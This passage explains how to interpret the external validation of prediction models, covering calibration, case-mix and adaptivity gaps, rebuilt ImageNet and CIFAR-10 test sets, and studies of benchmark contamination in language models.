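Later work refined the benchmarks. *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings* replaces the artificial outcomes with a formula. In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues address the same problem with propensity scores, which are estimated probabilities of belonging to one group rather than another. The classifier in DISDE also estimates such probabilities.

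### Three steps for a thrombosis model

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) turn these ideas into a three-step procedure in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*. They illustrate it with a logistic regression model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. The model uses seven patient characteristics and the D-dimer blood test, and was fitted to 1,295 primary-care patients, 22% of whom had a clot.

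The analyst first measures how much the new patients differ from the original ones by fitting a membership model, which predicts which dataset a patient belongs to. If this model has an AUC of 0.5, it cannot distinguish the two groups. Unlike the classifier in DISDE, the membership model uses the outcome as well as the features, so a change in the relationship between them can also make the groups distinguishable. The analyst also compares the two datasets on the mean and spread of the prediction model's log odds, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the predicted risk. A wider spread should raise the prediction model's AUC.

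The second step measures performance in the new patients. Besides the AUC, Debray and colleagues use two measures of calibration, both of which come from fitting a simple logistic regression to the new outcomes with the model's log odds as the only feature:

log odds of the outcome = a + b · (predicted log odds).

The calibration slope, b, is 1 if the predictions are spread out correctly, below 1 if they are too extreme and above 1 if they are not extreme enough. Calibration-in-the-large is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It is negative if the predicted risks are too high on average and positive if they are too low.

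| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Patients with a clot | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUC of the membership model | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUC of the thrombosis model (0.79 originally) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration slope | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |

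The third step combines the results. Study 1 has nearly the same patients as the original data, so Debray and colleagues regard it as a test of reproducibility, meaning performance in new samples from the same population. Studies 2 and 3 have different patients, so they test whether the model can be transported to another population. The AUC rose in both, as expected from the wider spread of predicted risks. The researchers consider the model adequate in all three studies, once its intercept is adjusted in study 1 and its intercept and slope in study 3.

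The label "reproducibility" makes the result of study 1 sound better than it is. A value of −0.52 means the model overstates the odds of a clot by a factor of 1.7, so a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of about 13%. The standard error is 0.11, so the overstatement is very unlikely to be noise. The features are distributed almost as before but the outcome is rarer, so the relationship between them has changed, even if only in the overall level of risk.

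### Overfitting or a changed relationship?

A calibration slope below 1 in new data has two common explanations. The model may be overfitted, which makes its predictions too extreme for any new cases, including ones from P. Or the coefficients may have been right for P, but the features have weaker effects in Q. Debray and colleagues say that overfitting is the usual cause but that changed effects are also possible.

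The calibration slope in cross-validation can separate overfitting from a changed relationship, because it reflects overfitting without any change in population. The slope on the training cases can't, because fitting the model makes it exactly 1. If the slope is 0.80 both in cross-validation and on the new data, overfitting explains why it is below 1. If it is 0.98 in cross-validation and 0.67 on the new data, the relationship has probably changed.

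For a continuous outcome, the calibration slope is the slope from regressing the outcome on the prediction. In the least-squares example, suppose that ‖θ‖² = 1, so that the 20 features explain half the variance of the outcome in P. The features have the same distribution in Q, and the coefficients differ by ‖δ‖² = 0.10 as before. Every coefficient could be 32% weaker in Q, or some could be weaker and others stronger so that the changes cancel (δ · θ = 0). The slopes are approximately as follows.

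| Training cases | On P | On Q, all effects weaker | On Q, changes cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

When all effects are weaker, the slope on Q divided by the slope on P is 0.68 in both rows, which is the true ratio of the coefficients. The analyst should use the fold models for both slopes, because with five folds and 100 cases the fold models' slope on P is 0.75 rather than 0.80.

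When the changes cancel, the slope is the same on both populations, although the model's expected squared error is 0.10 higher on Q in both versions. An unchanged slope is therefore weak evidence of an unchanged relationship. An overfitted model's slope can also fall when the relationship hasn't changed, if the features with the worst-estimated coefficients vary more in Q.

In the thrombosis data, overfitting should be slight, since the original dataset had about 285 patients with a clot and the model has only eight features. A slope clearly below 1 would therefore suggest weaker effects in the new data. The slopes in studies 1 and 2 are 0.90 and 0.88, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.08, so both are compatible with a slope of 1. Even the slope of 1.12 in study 3 is only two standard errors above 1.

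### Does the disease cause the features?

So far, a change in patient mix has meant a change in the features. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) argues that this definition is right only when the features cause the outcome. It defines a change in patient mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process leading from causes to effects stays the same.

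In prognosis, the features usually precede the outcome. High blood pressure, for example, contributes to later heart attacks, so a different patient mix changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). Suppose that 20% of people with hypertension and 5% of other people have a heart attack within ten years, and that a model predicts exactly these risks. The model stays calibrated when the patient mix changes, but its discrimination can change. Its AUC is 0.68 in a clinic where a quarter of the patients have hypertension but only 0.54 in one where 90% do, because most of those patients get the same prediction.

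In diagnosis, the outcome usually causes the features, as pneumonia causes fever. A different patient mix then means that pneumonia is more or less common, while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose that 80% of patients with pneumonia have a fever and 20% of the others do. The AUC of fever as a test is 0.80 however common pneumonia is, because the AUC compares patients with and without the disease, regardless of how many there are of each. But the probability that a patient with a fever has pneumonia is 50% if a fifth of all patients have the disease, and 80% if half of them do. A model fitted to the first group of patients would therefore be miscalibrated in the second, although its discrimination would be unchanged.

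In the pneumonia example, DISDE would find a changed relationship, since the same fever now indicates a higher risk. Collecting new features would be excessive, because the odds of pneumonia are four times as high for every patient, with or without a fever, and adjusting only the model's intercept corrects this. Cai and colleagues note that an analyst can apply their decomposition to the outcome instead of the features, which would attribute the change to how common the disease is.

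If a model's AUC and calibration are both the same at a new hospital, the hospital probably has similar patients, so the test was easy. A prognostic model whose calibration stays the same while its AUC changes has passed a harder test. The prediction that calibration will stay the same is exact only for a model that is perfectly calibrated in P, and only for kinds of patients that occur in P. A change in patient mix alone can worsen an overfitted model's calibration if the new patients have features for which its predictions were already wrong.

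To test the theory, van Amsterdam used 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models from a published review. For each validation, he calculated the relative change in the part of the AUC above 0.5. Under the theory, these changes should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. Their variance was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 15.1.

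The result supports the theory, but only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were diagnostic. The variance also includes sampling noise, which could explain some of the difference if the prognostic validations had fewer patients with the outcome. The review had no figures on calibration, so it could not test half of the theory.

Many real models don't fit either type neatly, as van Amsterdam acknowledges. In the thrombosis model, a swollen calf and an abnormal D-dimer test are effects of a clot, while recent surgery and cancer are among its causes. In study 1 of the three validation studies, clots were less common than in the original data (16% against 22%). If that were the only change, calibration-in-the-large would be −0.39, close to the observed −0.52, and the AUC would stay about the same, as it did. Clots were even less common in study 2, where the same assumption gives −0.64.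 The observed value was −0.05, because the patients' features already indicated lower risks, as in a typical prognostic model.

Neither pattern fits study 3. Clots were as common as in the original data, but far fewer patients had an abnormal D-dimer test (52% against 69%), and the model greatly underestimated the risk. These patients were in secondary care, where Debray and colleagues suggest the model lacks important predictors. The referring doctors may have noticed signs of a clot that the eight features do not record.

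## Rebuilt test sets and models that cannot be refitted

Most of the comparisons so far require fitting a method several times to parts of the original data. For a large neural network, this may take too much computation. Developers also often release a model without its training data, and an outside analyst can then only test the finished model.

Testing the same model on old and new data removes the sample-size term and training-set luck, but it requires a trustworthy score on the old data. Developers of image classifiers and language models measure progress on benchmarks, which are public datasets with a fixed test set, and many adjust their designs until the score on that test set improves. This has the same effect as tuning on cross-validation folds, except that many research groups contribute to it over many years. The original score may be too good as a result, so a worse score on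 new data does not necessarily mean that the population has changed.

### Adaptivity, distribution and sampling gaps

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, studied this problem by building new test sets for two image benchmarks. Let T be a model's error on the original test set and V its error on the new one. The difference has three parts:

V − T = [R_P(f) − T] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)] + [V − R_Q(f)].

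The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the original test set overstates the model's performance on P. It also includes that test set's sampling noise, which is small when the set has 10,000 images or more. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, which is the shift term from the raw gap. The last bracket is the sampling gap, or new-data noise, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap.

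Of the three gaps, only the sampling gap has a known likely size. With 10,000 new images, a 95% confidence interval for a model's accuracy extends at most 1 percentage point either way. The other two gaps depend on R_P(f), which nobody can observe once developers have tuned against the original test set, so for a single model, any split between these two gaps fits the data equally well.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

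CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. Its creators paid students to pick suitable pictures from a collection of 80 million, each filed under a search keyword. Recht and colleagues used the same collection and found the 25 most common keywords for each class. One of them took the students' role and chose about 9,000 candidates, and another took the original researchers' role and removed unclear images. They then drew about 2,000 images in the same keyword proportions as the original and removed near-duplicates. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete.

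ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its creators never published the labels of the official test set, so most papers report accuracy on a second set of 50,000 labelled images. Recht and colleagues rebuilt this second set. They collected candidate images from the photo site Flickr and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that showed a given object.

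An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. A clear picture of a goldfish might score 1.0, while a blurred picture of a goldfish partly hidden by a plant might score 0.5. The grids also included some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each original class. They then drew ten new images per class to match that distribution.

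Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, a common network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, the weakest | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
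| ImageNet | ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

### What many models reveal that one cannot

Recht and colleagues compared models from about a decade of research to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so tuning should have inflated their scores more. Suppose a fifth of every improvement on the original test set came from fitting its images, and the new images were equally hard. Each point gained on the original test set would then bring only 0.8 points on the new one.

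The researchers found that models with higher original accuracy had smaller drops. Across models, each extra point of original accuracy went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test set (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set (1.07 to 1.19). The ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning was unlikely to explain the drops.

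A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because harder images can produce one without any help from better models. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues describe, each classifier has a skill and each image a difficulty, and accuracy is

Φ( (skill − average difficulty) / √(1 + variance of difficulty) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy puts it on a scale where a uniform increase in difficulty lowers every classifier by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, lowering every classifier by 0.46 turns 93.5% into 85.4% and 98.4% into 95.4%, almost exactly the observed results. The stronger classifier loses fewer percentage points because it had fewer images near its limit.

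By this measure, the later CIFAR-10 models lost about as much as the earlier ones, which is still evidence against growing adaptivity. The ImageNet result is less clear. The best model fell by 0.36 and AlexNet, an earlier model, by 0.31. The slightly larger drop could reflect tuning, but it could also mean that difficulty varies more among the new images.

The comparison across models also cannot rule out an adaptivity gap of the same size for every model. If tuning had added three points to every score, the slope would not change. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling out such a gap would probably require new images from the original data collection.

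One of their checks comes close for CIFAR-10. They divided the 50,000 training images into five parts, held out one part at a time, and refitted three models on the other four parts plus the 10,000 original test images, so each training set still had 50,000 images. If developers had tuned their designs to the original test images, accuracy should have been lower on the held-out training images.

| Model | Original test set | Held-out training images, average | New test set |
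|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.6% | 93.8% | 84.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7% | 96.3% | 89.7% |
| Shake-Shake | 97.1% | 97.3% | 93.0% |

Accuracy was slightly higher instead, so the adaptivity gap for these three models seems to be close to zero. The held-out images are not perfectly fresh, since developers had used them to train earlier designs. But developers favored designs that did well on the test images, and this had no visible effect on accuracy. Running the refitted models on the new test set as well would have completed a same-subset comparison.

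Similar evidence is harder to get for ImageNet because its training images come from several search engines, while its 50,000 tuning images come almost entirely from Flickr. A difference in a model's performance on the two sets could therefore be due to their different sources.

### Looking for the harder images

Recht and colleagues tested several explanations for the CIFAR-10 drop. About 8% of the original test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, which made them easy to classify. Removing them would lower the accuracy of a model that scores 93% by only 0.6 points. Retuning a network for the new images raised its accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%.

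They also trained a classifier to tell old test images from new ones, using 1,600 of each. Its best accuracy was 53.1%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Under the DISDE method, described in the previous section, this result would suggest that the features had not changed and that nearly all the drop came from a changed relationship. But a classifier trained on 3,200 images may be too weak to detect the difference.

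Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images in both sets, and on average did about as well on the new ones (0.8 points better). The experiment was small, but it suggests that whatever made the new images harder for the networks had little effect on people.

The clearest result came from ImageNet. The researchers built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using stricter rules about selection frequency, and checked the labels in all three sets by hand.

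| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Changing the selection rule alone moved accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the spread between nearly all the neural networks the researchers tested. A small error in matching selection frequencies could therefore explain much of the drop. The researchers measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for the original images and 0.73 for the matched new ones, so by their measurements the matching did not make the new images harder.

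### Why noisy matching made the new images harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that those measurements were misleading. Each selection frequency came from only about ten workers. These measurements are right on average for any given image, but using them to choose images introduces a bias.

Suppose workers select clear images 90% of the time and ambiguous ones 60% of the time. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images, so 80% of theirs are clear, compared with only 20% of the unfiltered Flickr candidates. If eight of ten workers selected an ImageNet image, it is probably a clear image that happened to get slightly fewer selections than expected, and its true selection frequency averages 0.86. A Flickr image with the same score is more likely an ambiguous one that happened to get more selections than expected,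 and its true frequency averages 0.69. Matching the two on their measured selection frequency of 0.8 therefore pairs an easier old image with a harder new one.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a whole test set. Let p_1 be the distribution of selection frequencies in ImageNet and p_F the distribution among the Flickr candidates. To match ImageNet, an analyst accepts a candidate with probability proportional to p_1/p_F at its selection frequency s. If the measurements are exact, p_F cancels:

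p_F(s) · p_1(s)/p_F(s) = p_1(s).

With noisy measurements, the analyst evaluates the ratio at the measured frequency and not at s, so the cancellation is incomplete. If p_F is a Beta(α, β) distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1), p_1 is Beta(α + 1, β), and n workers judge each image, the accepted images follow

[n/(n + α + β)] · p_1 + [(α + β)/(n + α + β)] · p_F.

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new test set is distributed like the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the share is 9%. It approaches zero only as the number of workers grows without limit, and collecting more images does not reduce it.

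The original check could not reveal this because it reused the measurements that had determined which images were included, so images that had scored well by luck still looked good. Engstrom and colleagues therefore asked 40 new workers to judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, which put the new images 4.5 points behind instead of 2 points ahead. Both averages were higher than before, probably because the researchers screened their workers, but workers could not tell which dataset an image came from.

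The original study's data show the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points. When they matched on five workers' judgements and checked the result with the remaining workers, the average from the first five was 2 to 3 points too high.

### How much of the ImageNet drop remains

Engstrom and colleagues corrected the gap by estimating what accuracy would be if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ones. Some noise in the 40 new judgements still affects simple reweighting, so they tried two further corrections. The jackknife estimates the remaining bias from how the result changes when it leaves out one worker's judgements. The other method fits a statistical model of the true frequencies that allows for noise in the judgements.

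| Correction | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting with 40 judgements per image | 5.7 |
| Reweighting with the jackknife | 4.6 |
| Statistical model of true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

By the last estimate, 8.1 of the 11.7 points come from the difference in selection frequency. These points are still part of the distribution gap, because the new images are harder. But the matching procedure introduced this difficulty, so it is poor evidence that classifiers fail on a faithful copy of ImageNet.

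As Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge, the correction does not separate the adaptivity gap from the rest of the distribution gap, because they could not observe accuracy on the original population either. If the reweighted new images are at least as hard as the original population, the adaptivity gap averages at most the remaining 3.6 points. Some of that remainder may come from further biases. The statistical model does not account for differences in how readily workers select any image, and the original images have passed two rounds of judgement, several years apart, while the new ones have passed only one.

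The correction also lowers the slope across ImageNet models from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Gains on the original test set no longer come with larger gains on the new images, though there is still no clear sign of diminishing returns. The lower end of the interval is 0.92, so a small part of each improvement could be specific to the original test set.

### Memorized items in language-model benchmarks

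The adaptivity gap can be much larger for language models, because their training text comes mostly from the internet and may include the test questions with their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers from 20 benchmarks. The ranking of the models changed when they got no credit for those questions. This penalty may take away too much credit, since a model might have solved some of the questions even if it had never seen them.

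Comparing memorized with unmemorized questions in the same benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of memorization. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on multiple-choice medical questions that they could reconstruct. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025), older models had 47.2% lower accuracy on memorized questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Memorization is unlikely to have made those questions harder. The two groups of questions must differ in other ways, so neither comparison identifies the adaptivity gap or the distribution gap.

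Comparing models by the date of their training data requires a model old enough to serve as a clean reference, and there may not be one. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tried this comparison with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and found no such model for nine of the benchmarks.

The closest equivalent of the rebuilt image test sets is GSM1k, an earlier set of 1,000 new problems modeled on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), GSM1k's makers matched the two sets on the share of people who solve each problem, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems, although the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to lose more (r² = 0.36). Extra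 difficulty that affected all models equally would not explain that pattern, so memorization probably contributed. But the drop is the sum of the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap, so it measures the adaptivity gap alone only if the matching was perfect.

A later dispute shows how easily matching can fail. GSM-Symbolic, another set of new arithmetic problems, takes 100 questions from GSM8K and changes the names and numbers in each to make 50 variants. The paper that introduced it reported lower accuracy on the variants across 25 models and took this as a sign that the models could not really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for differences in difficulty between the 100 questions, and found a significant change in accuracy in only eight.

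The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the statistically significant difference in four of the eight models. As with the ImageNet images, an unnoticed difference between the test sets had looked like a weakness in the models. The loss of significance does not prove that memorization had no effect, because a moderate effect would be hard to detect with only 100 original questions.

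One way to avoid noisy matching is to use questions whose difficulty is already known precisely. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses ten years of mathematics questions from a national exam, along with the error rates of candidates nationwide. Models did no better on questions published before their training data ended than on later ones. The error rates are only a proxy for difficulty, because the benchmark turns multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones.

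*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses new questions to investigate why language models do surprisingly well on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, even when all the nouns are missing. The models may have memorized the questions, or they may rely on telltale wording that the questions share. The study uses 168 newly written questions in the style of MNLI and 148 without such wording, none of which any model could have memorized.

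When nouns were removed from the questions, eight models kept 50% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on the MNLI-style questions, about as much as on MNLI itself, and 37% to 57% on the others. This suggests that shared wording is the main cause. The new questions were easier than the old ones, but the conclusion does not require them to be equally hard.

### Disguising the same tasks

An analyst can also keep the old tasks and change only what a model might recognise. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults in public software projects. Working as an agent, a model explores the project's files and edits the code, and it passes if the repaired program passes a set of tests. The projects are so widely used that models have probably seen the code, and often the repair. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026),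 OpenAI has stopped reporting results on this benchmark for that reason.

The disguise has four layers:

1. Rewrite the description of the fault in different words.
2. Rename the project's files, functions and variables consistently.
3. Change the order of functions within files.
4. Rewrite the code around the fault without changing what it does.

The researchers ran the projects' tests to check that the third and fourth layers left the fault in place and broke nothing else. A translation layer converts the invented names back to the originals when the agent runs a command, so the underlying program stays the same.

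| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The figure for Gemini comes from the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, so it isn't comparable with the others. In the three models tested on each layer separately, renaming had the largest effect, at 6.0 to 7.4 points, and rewording the description had almost no effect.

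These drops could still mean that the disguise makes the tasks harder. An invented name may describe a function less well than the real one, which would hinder even a programmer who had never seen the project. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the same disguise to 110 tasks that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. If d_old and d_new are the drops on the two sets of tasks, then

effect of familiarity = d_old − d_new = 11.2 − 0.0 = 11.2 points.

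The second drop estimates the distribution gap that the disguise creates, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of the adaptivity gap. Among the recent studies, this is the best design for an existing model because it checks for added difficulty instead of assuming there is none.

The control is weak, however. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of the 110 new tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. If the disguise had reduced its success by the same proportion as on the old tasks, it would have solved only four or five fewer, a difference that chance could easily hide. The number of actions the model took is more informative. The disguise increased that number by 76% on the old tasks and 8% on the new ones, as one would expect if the model had been relying on familiar names.

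The estimate also covers familiarity with a project, not just memorized repairs. A model trained on a popular project's code may have learned its layout without having seen the particular fault. That knowledge is useful in practice, at least to people who work on the same project. Whether it counts as inflation depends on whether the score is meant to predict performance on familiar or unfamiliar software.

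### Exposing a model on purpose

Controlling which items a model sees is the cleanest way to remove differences in difficulty. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depends on an arbitrary private fact, so a model that has not seen that fact can only be right by chance.

He split the tasks into two balanced halves and trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. Each adapter learned the private facts for one half, with every training record repeated 32 times. Every task therefore has a result from an adapter trained on its answer and from one that was not. The task is identical in both cases, so the distribution gap is zero by design, and the difference in accuracy measures the effect of exposure alone.

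| Model | Type of task | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

All four 95% intervals exclude zero. Rewording the tasks hardly changed the effect, which ranged from 3.21 to 10.31 points, and renaming their data structures or functions still left an effect of 2.80 to 5.60 points. A benchmark made only by rewording old questions would therefore miss much of the inflation.

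Analysts cannot subtract these numbers from other scores as a correction. On a real benchmark, a model can solve many questions without having seen them, so exposure can raise its score by less. The effect also depends on how often the answers occur in training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) varied this by training small language models from scratch on text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, while further training on fresh text reduced the gain. Analysts rarely know how many copies an existing model's training text contained or how much fresh text followed them.
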